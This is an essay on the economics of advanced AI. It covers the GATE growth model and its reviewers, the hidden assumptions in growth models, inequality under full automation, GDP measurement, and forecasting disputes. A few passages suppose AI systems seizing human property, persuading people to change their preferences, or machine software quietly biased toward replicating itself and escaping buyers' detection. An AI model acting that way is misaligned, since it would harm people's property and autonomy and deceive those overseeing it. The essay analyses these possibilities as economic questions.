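The planner invests so much because AI that could do all human work would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. Suppose spending $25 trillion today brought full automation forward from eleven years away to ten, earning an extra $50 trillion ten years from now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that gain is worth $31 trillion today, so the investment pays. At 10 percent, it is worth $19 trillion and the investment loses money. A company that expected to capture only a tenth of the benefit would value its share at about $3 trillion even at the lower rate.

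Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say it puzzles them. Making the planner undervalue research barely changed investment in 2025, perhaps because the undervaluing applies to research but not to buying chips. With doubt about full automation added as well, investment fell to around 15 percent of world output, still about $16 trillion. They list other possible reasons for the gap, including future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits and the unknown cost of robots. They also accept that GATE may have important flaws that investors can see.

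Epoch AI had already called this kind of result unrealistic when it announced the model, which produced an immediate investment of nearly $20 trillion a year. It attributed the result to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when in practice it would often need robots. An investor who expects robots to be slow or expensive has a good reason to spend less than the planner.

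The planner can also direct the whole world's output, which no investor can do. The world saves about 27 percent of its output, and at GATE's default values, replacing worn-out buildings and machines takes about the same amount. Putting 24 percent of output into AI would therefore force people to cut consumption drastically or let the rest of the capital stock decay. The planner can order this for the sake of later gains, but investors would have to persuade savers around the world to lend them the money. Much of the gap probably reflects this difference rather than a mistake by investors.

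Even so, companies may still be underinvesting. If GATE overstates the best investment tenfold, the right figure is still $2.5 trillion, more than three times what the four companies planned for 2026. Investors may also be holding back partly for reasons that make sense for them but harm everyone else, such as the risk that competitors will copy their research. Because GATE doesn't include investors, it can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

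The timing of investment also depends on the model. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes another simulation that calculates the best path of AI investment. If AI only automates tasks, the best share of output to invest generally rises over time, because the benefits build up slowly. If AI only speeds up innovation, the share starts high and falls as ideas get harder to find. Outside the AI industry, GATE includes only automation, yet its planner immediately invests a quarter of world output in AI.

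### Too fast, too slow or both?

Epoch AI asked outsiders to review GATE before deciding on its next steps, and it published a review by the economist Ben Golub. Golub called the model an impressive achievement and expected its treatment of AI technology to become a benchmark. He particularly liked its emphasis on bottlenecks. He mainly criticized the model for keeping the elasticity between tasks constant. AI that now does routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, and Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if such relations change. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed.

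Golub doubted that the world necessarily does too little AI research. Companies ignore some of its benefits to others, but also some of its dangers, including weapons and political instability. Slower development could therefore be better for society, even if it lowers output. GATE's planner counts only consumption, so the $25 trillion is at most the best investment for a world where AI poses no such risks.

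Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE was much too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he objected to "fatal assumptions" that, in his view, amount to ignoring superhuman performance. AI that thinks faster or better than any person might speed up research and the building of chip factories in ways that GATE does not represent. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, the results were much less aggressive than what he considered the middle of the range. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so he was unsure whether different settings could have addressed some of his objections.

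Potlogea and Ho confirm his main point that AI in GATE cannot rapidly improve its own software without the whole economy growing by more than 1,000 percent a year. This rules out a separate software feedback loop like the one Davidson and colleagues simulate. Erdil and colleagues left out general technological progress partly because it would often make growth infinite at a finite date, which their method for finding the best investment path cannot handle.

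The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. Both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimates. Benzell imagined that AI able to do all non-physical work arrived the next day. If a quarter of all work can be done remotely, AI would have to take over practically all of it by 2027 for growth to exceed 20 percent, and there would be no time to build machines for the physical work.

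They were more troubled that the model cannot produce a scenario in which nothing dramatic happens, which a tool for exploring scenarios should be able to do. On the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, Benzell still got growth of 10 percent in 2030. A user who tries every slider and always gets a boom may conclude that the finding is robust, when it may only reflect the sliders' limited range.

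Benzell also found it absurd to assume a single elasticity for every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He suggested setting it low to reflect the few tasks that nothing can replace. Both hosts agreed with Greenblatt that GATE is not optimistic enough in one respect, because AI automates the entire simulated economy but nobody uses it to invent anything outside computing. Fradkin valued the model mainly because it lets technologists and economists see each other's assumptions.

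Potlogea and Ho see criticism of GATE as both too fast and too slow as a reason to take its results seriously, but errors in opposite directions may not cancel out. Leaving out adoption delays matters most in the first years, while leaving out superhuman research matters more once AI is highly capable. GATE's predictions could therefore be far too fast for 2027 and too slow for 2045. Epoch AI expects the model to predict poorly near and after full automation, when training in the simulation stops because no human tasks are left to learn.

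### Fitting the brakes to the answer

Potlogea and Ho worry that the more bottlenecks they add to moderate the model's results, the more they may be predetermining those results, so they kept the three frictions optional.

The worry is justified, because very different frictions can make the growth rate for 2027 look normal. A ten-year delay in adoption would do this, as would a permanent legal ban on AI in most jobs, but rapid growth would arrive in the late 2030s under the delay and might never come under the ban. A modeller who strengthened either friction until the 2027 growth rate looked right would also have determined the forecast for 2050, without any evidence about 2050.

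Leaving a friction out of the model also affects the results, even when the modeller does so to keep the model simple and avoid forcing a particular result. Under GATE's default settings, no law slows automation, displaced workers change jobs at once, and adoption takes no time. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz feared that by ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions, Epoch AI had missed the most interesting questions, about what to expect if AI does not take off.

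A better rule is to base each friction on direct evidence before looking at its effect on growth. Surveys can show how long firms take to adopt AI, and records of past layoffs can show how many displaced workers find new occupations. If the model's growth for 2027 is still far too high with these measurements included, something else is missing, and adding a friction just strong enough to correct the figure would only hide the problem.

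Potlogea and Ho never offered 23 percent as a forecast. Epoch AI recommends GATE for its qualitative lessons and warns that its numbers are much less reliable. Some may come from errors in the numerical search for the best path, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result survives. But the qualitative lessons depend partly on the numbers. The planner's huge early investment speeds up automation, and the speed of automation affects growth at every stage before automation is complete. An error in investment therefore distorts growth as well as timing.

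Benzell urged Besiroglu, one of GATE's creators, to let users set the saving rate themselves, and that change would help here. With a similar setting for AI investment, a user could enter what companies actually spent in 2025 and 2026 and see how much automation and growth the model predicts. If predicted growth for those years were still far above the actual rate, the fault would lie in the steps from computing power to output. If it were close, the planner would be the main source of the error, and the user could then try different paths of future spending.

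## What the models assume without saying so

GATE's planner spends all output on behalf of an average human household, so no setting in the model determines who owns the machines. Most growth models make a similar assumption, and few papers list it.

In February 2026, Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, argued that such omissions make most economic modelling of a world with human-level AI irrelevant or misleading. Kulveit says economists reduce an extremely complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. In this account, the mathematics is usually right, but the hard part is choosing what to keep, and economists learned to choose in an economy where only people own, spend and decide. Kulveit names Anton Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistake.

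### Who owns, who spends and who persuades

Most models assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit points out that ownership is often just a row in a database, and means little unless a state can and will enforce it. If AI systems did most of the work of courts, police and armies, people's claims to their machines would depend on how those systems behaved.

Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that own property would leave human property alone, even if they had no use for human workers, because seizing it might damage capital markets in general (AXRP podcast, episode 48, 2026). This deterrent weakens if AI systems can take human property without making their own property less secure. The legal scholar Peter Salib wants to give AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue, to reduce the risk that they attack humanity (AXRP, episode 44, 2025).

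AI systems might also acquire property so that someone harmed by an AI agent has somebody to sue. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two solutions: registering each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it, or making the agent a legal person with assets that a court can seize.

Standard models assume that only humans consume, but an AI system that owned assets and had goals could spend money too. This matters in one of Imas's toy economies, where machines could make 10,000 units of food. The machines' owners want only 200 units and the displaced workers have no income, so output collapses. AI systems with money and wants might buy the other 9,800 units. Output would then recover, but the workers would still have no income.

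Even without AI consumers, an economy could produce a lot and give people nothing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which each machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people. New machines inherit the software, so a version that makes slightly too many machines spreads. If buyers could see exactly what the software does, they would pay less for such machines and firms would stop using them. But if buyers have even slightly imperfect information, the market fails, because a small bias toward making machines increases replication more than it increases the chance of detection. In the only stable outcome, all output goes into new machines.

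Suppose, for example, that output is 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*), where *H* is the number of machines and *E*, the supply of electricity, is fixed at 1. Every machine wears out within a year. One machine produces 2 units; one unit replaces the machine and people consume the other. Three machines produce 3 units, all needed to replace the machines. GDP includes replacement investment, so it is 50 percent higher with three machines than with one, even though people consume nothing. Owners could presumably prevent this by installing checked software in every new machine, but the model does not allow for that.

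Models also assume that people know what they want and that the economy does not change their wants. Kulveit compares people among far more capable AI systems to five-year-olds among adults. Parents can change a child's wishes by explaining consequences or offering new experiences, often without coercion. The law protects children from some of this influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults might come to need similar protection.

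Persuasion would undermine the usual case for markets. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) notes that the theorem takes preferences as given and assumes people choose for themselves. An AI system that shops for people separates the chooser from the person who benefits. Hadfield and Koh add that random mistakes by such systems would mostly cancel out in a large market, but a shared bias could stop prices from reflecting what people want.

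### Workers that can copy themselves

Economists usually assume they can count the firms and workers in a market. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so it is unclear whether a thousand copies are one competitor or a thousand. Firms could also become much larger if AI lowers the cost of coordinating people, which helps limit their size. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one of a few giants.

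Copying also weakens a common argument, based on comparative advantage, that human work will stay valuable. A lawyer who types faster than any typist still hires one, because time spent typing is time away from legal work. An AI lawyer can run another copy to do the typing while it continues its legal work. If the copy costs one cent an hour, no employer will pay a person more than about one cent an hour for the same work. Comparative advantage would still hold, but nobody could live on the wage. If computing power is scarce, however, running the copy means giving up another use of the chips. In Restrepo's model, wages therefore approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, which could be high or low.

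### Growiec's hardware and software

The distinction between capital and labour may fail too. Companies can buy and copy AI like a machine, but it can learn and make decisions like a worker. Kulveit notes that slavery already made the distinction ambiguous.

One response is to divide inputs by what they do. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, define hardware as everything that performs physical action, including muscles, machines and computers. Software is everything that supplies instructions, including human thought and computer programs. Output is

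$$Y = F\big(\zeta N + K,\; A(hN + \psi\chi K)\big)$$

The first term is hardware, where each of *N* people supplies ζ units of physical labour and *K* is physical capital. The second term is software, where *A* is technical knowledge, *h* is people's average skill, ψ is the skill of computer programs and χ is the share of capital that consists of computers. People and machines can replace each other within each term, but production requires both hardware and software, so unlimited software running on today's hardware would raise output only up to a limit.

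When machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, ζ and χ are zero and the formula becomes the standard one for capital and labour. Computers change the result because they add to both hardware and software. Once they do most of the thinking, doubling the capital stock roughly doubles both, and therefore output. Growth then no longer depends on the number of people.

Growiec, in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, expects transformative AI to raise growth about tenfold and push labour's share of income towards zero, unless misaligned AI causes a catastrophe first. Standard models with full automation make the same predictions, which suggests that these predictions do not depend much on dividing inputs into capital and labour.

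The framework still relies on inputs that are far from present data. Its baseline assumes that programs can do all essential thinking, but Growiec and colleagues use US data from 1968 to 2019, when programs could not. It also assumes that energy, raw materials and data are plentiful, and it does not address who owns the computers or who consumes the output.

### Ten assumptions at 60 percent

Kulveit uses a short calculation to show how quickly hidden assumptions can make a result unreliable. Suppose an analysis relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and the result would reverse if any of them failed. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

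That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for Moll and Imas's five conditions for double-digit growth. Suppose there is an even chance that people keep control of AI, and that each assumption has a 95 percent chance of holding if they do and a 25 percent chance if they don't. Each is still 60 percent likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now 30 percent, about fifty times Kulveit's figure. Secure property, human consumers and stable preferences probably share a cause of this kind. Kulveit also warns that assumptions can conflict, as when an economist assumes both that anyone can copy AI and that comparative advantage will protect wages.

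The calculation is also right only if the failure of any one assumption would reverse the conclusion. If only three of the ten could do so, the chance that all three hold would be 22 percent, even if they were independent. One reader of Kulveit's argument raised this point, asking for examples of conclusions that actually fail and doubting that AI consumers or persuasive AI would undercut predictions of explosive output or a falling labour share. Checking each assumption against three conclusions mostly supports the reader.

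| Assumption that fails | Explosive output | Falling labour share | Most people get richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property is secure | Survives if the new owners keep investing | Survives | Fails for people who lose their property |
| Only humans consume | Survives, with less risk of weak demand | Survives | Doubtful, because AI systems compete for goods |
| Preferences are stable | Mostly survives | Survives unless people come to prefer human work | Hard to judge, because the standard of "better off" changes |
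| Firms and agents are countable | Survives unless a few giants restrict output | Survives | Depends on who owns the giants |
| Capital is distinct from labour | Survives | Depends on whether AI earnings count as wages | Depends on who receives those earnings |

On these judgements, Kulveit's criticism is much stronger against predictions about human welfare than against predictions about output. The labour share also needs a careful definition. If AI systems owned themselves and statisticians counted their pay as wages, the labour share could approach 100 percent while people earned almost nothing.

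### Would inequality grow without end?

Kulveit named two examples of the modelling being criticised: Acemoglu's ten-year calculation and *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about inequality by Trammell and Patel (2025). Trammell and Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt the process. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised wages. Under full automation, labour would no longer be a bottleneck, so this correction would disappear.

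Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 percent a year on it. One reinvests 80 percent of its income and the other 50 percent, so their fortunes grow by 16 and 10 percent a year. After 50 years the first family is 14 times as rich as the second, and after a century about 200 times. The second family is still more than 100 times as rich after 50 years as it was at the start, so the growing inequality does not imply poverty.

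Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For US incomes it is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63. They estimate that full automation would raise it to perhaps 0.95 even if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no losses of wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. It would rise further if the rich saved more or earned higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect both, partly because many of the most profitable young companies are open only to large private investors.

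Their stated assumptions are:

- Machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant.
- Some people persistently save more or earn higher returns than others.
- No war, confiscation or reckless heir breaks up the largest fortunes.
- Governments do not redistribute wealth on a large scale.

The argument also needs assumptions that they leave unstated:

- AI systems own no wealth themselves and manage human wealth faithfully.
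- States go on protecting human property after they stop needing human workers and soldiers.
- AI does not persuade owners to spend their fortunes or give them away.

A commenter on the essay argues that AI systems would probably end up owning most capital, because they would know more about the new economy than people do. Human heirs would then not inherit nearly everything, although wealth could still become concentrated. Trammell and Patel do discuss who would control the state, and suggest that people could keep political power because even those no longer needed for production may be able to cause great destruction, for example with biological weapons. The commenter replies that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that people's ability to cause such destruction would give the state a reason to want fewer of them. Zvi Mowshowitz,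 in *Dos Capital*, also complains that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated and are sometimes false.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) challenged the essay with ordinary supply and demand. He explains that firms pay less for each extra unit of capital, while savers supply it only if the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Capital's share of income can therefore rise without reaching 100 percent. To reach it, machines must replace people perfectly, or the return on capital must stay permanently above what savers require. Rapid progress makes that harder by making equipment obsolete. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want 3 percent for waiting, capital has to earn 33 percent.

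Solow's production function with an elasticity of two allows a test. In it, the return on capital falls towards a floor as capital accumulates.

| Floor on the yearly return | Does capital grow without limit? | Capital's eventual share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | Approaches 100% |
| 32% | No | 97% |
| 25% | No | 76% |
| 10% | No | 30% |

The table shows no sharp break at the 33 percent threshold, although Albrecht calls a labour share of zero a knife-edge. A floor just below the threshold still gives capital 97 percent. Even a capital share of 76 percent could mean extreme inequality. If everyone earned the same wage and capital were as unequally distributed as US shareholdings, which have a Gini coefficient of about 0.9, the Gini coefficient for income would be 0.68, above the current record. It could never exceed 0.76, so inequality would not grow without end. Obsolescence may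 also slow growth less than Albrecht suggests, because an obsolete chip still works and the same saving buys more computing power next year.

Albrecht's second objection is to the progressive global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they respond by supplying less capital until the return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines and earn lower wages. In this model, workers without capital lose at least as much in wages as the tax raises, so they do not gain in the long run even if they receive all the revenue. This argument is strong while most people live on wages, but weak once wages are a negligible part of income. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth even then.

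Trammell later questioned the premise of full automation. People may want a human musician even when a robot plays equally well. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, describes a consumer whose satisfaction is

$$u = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. This consumer cares far more about machine-made goods, but can eventually have enough of them. With *L* fixed at 1, human services take 9 percent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10. Standard models rule this out by assuming that people divide their budgets in the same way however rich they are. Here the failure of a hidden assumption does reverse a conclusion, since labour's share rises.

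Trammell still expects labour's share to fall in the long run, because machines will keep inventing goods that raise the limit on satisfaction. He compares this to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today as rivals multiplied. It is much less certain that new products can displace human company as easily.

### What would 30 percent growth measure?

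In a model with a single good, 30 percent growth means 30 percent more of that good. A real economy has millions of goods, which statisticians have to add up using prices. Trammell calls the single "output" of standard models an awkward chimera. Treating many goods as one is a small problem when quantities change slowly but a severe one when some grow a thousandfold.

Suppose people spend half their income on AI services and half on human services. Over 30 years, the quantity of AI services grows a thousandfold while the quantity of human services stays the same. AI services become so cheap that they account for only 10 percent of spending.

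| Prices used | Growth over 30 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prices at the start | 500-fold | 23% |
| Prices updated every year | About 8-fold | 7% |
| Prices at the end | 1.1-fold | 0.4% |

The middle row assumes that the AI share of spending falls by the same amount each time quantity doubles. All three rows describe the same economy. Statistical agencies generally update the prices they use frequently, but a forecaster whose model has only one good has not predicted which of these figures they would publish.

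New goods make the comparison even harder. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who measure wealth in horses, cheese, yurts and songs. A sufficiently rich Mongolian would rather have one smartphone than twice as many horses. No number of horses would match the phone's value to that person, so a growth rate that spans the economies before and after smartphones has no clear meaning.

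Many benefits of AI might also have no price. If a family's robot cooks dinner at home, GDP includes the robot and the ingredients but not the cooking, whereas a restaurant meal counts in full. A free AI tutor could replace paid lessons and lower GDP while pupils learn more. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that prices and GDP could diverge sharply from human benefit, and proposes judging economic activity by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well. The aim is reasonable, but Ruan deliberately gives no universal formula, so this standard cannot yet replace GDP in a growth forecast.

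GDP can also exaggerate the benefits of growth. If two countries each build ten times as many military drones, measured output rises even though neither may be safer. Lawsuits and advertising can work the same way. In the example based on Ely and Szentes's model, GDP was highest when people consumed nothing.

Forecasts of explosive growth would be more informative if they stated which prices they use and reported human consumption separately from investment. It would also help to report physical quantities, such as energy use, computing power and the number of working robots, because statisticians can compare them across decades without deciding what a new product is worth. They could use these quantities to confirm that the number of machines was growing by 30 percent a year, but not to establish whether people were better off.

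## What history can say, and why experts still disagree

Growth rates have changed greatly over human history, and both sides of the debate use this record to judge whether growth rates could rise tenfold again. According to Davidson, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but the growth of total world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years.

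Both facts can be true because they concern different quantities. Davidson pointed out in an exchange with the economist Benjamin Jones that between 10,000 BC and 1500, better technology mostly fed more people and hardly raised output per person. Total output therefore grew with the population. Someone who starts from the past 150 years will treat 2 percent growth as normal and ask why AI should speed it up when electricity and computers did not, while someone who starts from the shifts from foraging to farming and then to industry will see the recent steady growth as a pause in a longer acceleration.

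### Curves in which growth rises with output

The longer record suggests a formula in which the growth rate *g* depends on the size of the economy:

$$g = c\,Y^{\beta}$$

Here *Y* is world output and *c* is a constant. If β is zero, the growth rate is constant. If β is 0.5, the growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples. Any positive β makes output infinite at a finite date, because each doubling takes less time than the last. A positive β fits the economist Michael Kremer's reading of the record, which relies on the feedback loop between output, population and ideas.

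The table starts from growth of 3 percent a year, about the present rate for the world.

| β | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 0.25 | 120 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 67 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |

The date depends heavily on β, and estimates of β vary with the period used to fit the curve. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) puts average world growth since 1900 at about 3 percent a year. A curve with β at 0.5 that matches this average would have growth rising from 1.4 percent in 1900 to about 8 percent in 2020, but actual growth has been fairly steady. Economists therefore find acceleration when they fit the curve to the past 10,000 years, but almost none when they fit it to the past century.

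Davidson plausibly attributes the break to falling birth rates. If growth stopped accelerating because higher output no longer produced more workers, then extending the old curve to 2100 assumes that AI will let higher output produce more labour again. In that case, the long record is some evidence about what would happen if machines replaced people, but none about whether or when they will.

The early data are poor as well, so Jones, drawing on work by Lant Pritchett, uses a simple argument instead of the estimates. US income per person is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive. At 2 percent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years. If growth had always been that fast, Americans would have been on the edge of starvation around 1790, and nobody could have lived before then. Growth in income per person must therefore have been close to zero for most of history.

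That argument shows that growth accelerated greatly, but not whether it rose smoothly, as the formula requires, or jumped once in the 19th century. A single jump would give no reason to expect another. Sparse data can make a jump look smooth. If growth was 0.1 percent until 1800 and 2 percent afterwards, an economist with figures for only 1500 and 1900 would calculate an average of 0.6 percent and might mistake it for a stage in a gradual rise.

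Past extrapolations have failed in both directions. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis preferred S-curves, which rise exponentially at first and then level off, and in 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. In the standard S-curve, a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90 percent of its original rate, so early data reveal little about where the ceiling is.

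### Three percentage points or ten times?

Davidson's report had also made a simpler argument from the same record. Growth once rose about tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, has some precedent.

Benjamin Jones objected to this in a review of the report. The ratio depends almost entirely on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In percentage points, however, growth has risen by about three in either case, and Jones concluded that it has never risen by anything like thirty.

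Davidson replied with an imaginary conversation between two economists in 1600. The first notes that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so another tenfold rise is possible. The second answers that only a rise of about 0.3 points has a precedent, and that 3 percent growth is absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output. At 0.03 percent a year, one doubling takes 2,300 years, so this rule excludes the tiny rates that make ratios between growth rates meaningless.

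The example shows that reasoning in percentage points can fail, but Davidson chose the date knowing what came next. An economist in 1900 who expected another tenfold rise would have been wrong so far. The precedent does support Davidson's claim, which was only that people should not dismiss 30 percent growth out of hand.

Jones also asked what 30 percent growth would involve. In 25 years it would multiply income about 700 times (Jones rounds this to 1,000), several times the gain from the edge of starvation to the present American standard of living. Aeroplanes and pilots' skills would become worthless within a few years, and their owners and the pilots would try to block the change. Davidson thought that people could get much richer without such upheaval. World income per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level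 within 18 years would require growth of about 30 percent a year but no new inventions. It would still require an enormous amount of building. Jones replied that poor countries often fail to use existing technology, mainly because of bad government. Davidson had not explained how AI would solve this problem.

Jones and Davidson used the same theory of weak links but got different numbers. Jones calculated that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50 percent, while Davidson calculated a fourfold increase. The formula for partial automation gives Jones's result if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.37 and Davidson's if it is 0.67. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include values near both, so this part of the dispute is about a parameter that economists can try to measure.

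Jones's evidence from recent history is harder to answer. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year for decades, and computers have spread into most kinds of work, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Agriculture shows the same pattern over a longer period. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Jones added that some services would not improve much even if machines did all the work. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but adding more of them may cause traffic jams and does not get anyone across town faster, which would require a new invention.

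By the end of the exchange, the length of the boom mattered more than its peak growth rate. Growth of 30 percent a year for a century would multiply income about 250 billion times, which Jones regarded as practically infinite. Jones found a burst lasting perhaps a decade more plausible.

### What steady growth can rule out

In the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu used history to argue against starting from a very low probability of explosive growth. Growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so acceleration is something of a norm over the long run. Besiroglu also cited the double-digit catch-up growth of China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Clancy accepted both points as reasons to give explosive growth some chance, but noted that economists do not usually attribute any of these episodes to a sudden increase in intelligence.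 Catch-up growth also relied on technology that already existed elsewhere.

Clancy's main evidence was that US growth stayed steady as electricity, industrial chemistry and computers arrived. He explained this with a model in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, which get 1 percent more labour, but new ideas also become 1 percent harder to find. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at 2 percent. Rising wages have always given companies a reason to automate the work people still do, and research spending has increased, yet growth has not picked up.

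Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to speed up or become complete, and gave reasons why AI might do this when earlier machines did not. Each earlier machine handled a small part of production and forced firms to make costly changes around it. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and companies can buy computing power much faster than they can train engineers. Even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, Besiroglu thought AI could raise output ten- to a hundredfold, and that growth would probably be explosive if this took only decades. Besiroglu also thought lasting bottlenecks might make the eventual acceleration more sudden, because automating the last of them would release the productivity gains they had held back.

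Both theories therefore predict ordinary growth while automation is slow and incomplete, as it was in the 20th century. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether AI will break that pattern, and the century's steady growth is weak evidence either way. If Besiroglu's theory gave steady growth a 90 percent chance and Clancy's gave it 100 percent, the record would favour Clancy's theory by a factor of only 1.1. Jones and Tonetti's simulations support the same conclusion, because three very different futures in them share the same past. The record is strong evidence against any theory in which partial automation at the historical pace is enough to make growth explode.

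### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Even if the arguments are inconclusive, careful discussion might bring people's views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, and the rest were experts on various threats to humanity. One question was whether world output in any year before 2100 would be more than 15 percent above its previous peak.

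Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes incentives designed to make participants listen to each other. They worked in teams, could win prizes for well-argued explanations, and earned points for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

The superforecasters and AI experts did not converge during the tournament. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster's probability fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. The gap grew from 20 to 22.5 percentage points, and the experts' median went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

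The article describes 80 of the participants as AI experts, but only about 30 specialised in AI, and few of those answered this question. The table uses figures from Hadshar. Its middle column covers only forecasters who also answered a survey in the months after the tournament. The number of people is in brackets.

| Group | Median in the tournament | Median in the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
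| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The 25 percent in this table is the median of five people's forecasts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5 percent, close to the superforecasters' 3 percent. The survey had no rewards for accuracy and no discussion, so its answers may be less considered. But most of the 23 had not forecast this question in the tournament, and the five who had may have been unusually confident that growth would accelerate.

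The survey also shows how unstable such probabilities are. The AI experts gave a median probability of 15 percent to "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 percent. On a differently worded question about the same event by 2100, their median was 5 percent, even though an event cannot be less likely by a later date. Perhaps the first wording made people think about technology and the second about past growth. A tenfold gap between two groups means less if a change of wording can cut one group's answer to a third when it should have stayed the same or risen.

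In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One side gave this a 20 percent chance and the other 0.12 percent. The participants spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their views hardly changed either. Their failure to agree is only indirect evidence about growth, because they were chosen for their disagreement about catastrophe.

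### What economists and forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives a closer look at what people disagree about. It asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and to estimate the probability of each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory.

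The median forecast for annual growth was 2.5 percent in all five groups, including AI company staff. Economists on average gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance, but even in the rapid scenario they expected growth of only 3.5 percent. This forecast does not directly contradict models of full automation, because AI that is better than people at most tasks may still leave some essential tasks to them.

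The institute then split the experts' disagreement into two parts, how fast AI will improve and what capable AI would do to the economy. To illustrate the first, suppose two people both expect 2 percent growth without rapid AI progress and 3.5 percent with it. If one gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and the other 60 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.3 and 2.9 percent. To illustrate the second, suppose both give rapid progress a 40 percent chance and still expect 2 percent growth without it, but one expects 3 percent growth with it and the other 20 percent. Their overall forecasts are then 2.4 and 9.2 percent. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about AI's economic effects, which contradicts Cunningham's view that the main source is the pace of AI.

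Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups. The picture of two opposed camps comes largely from people who publish forecasts, who may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

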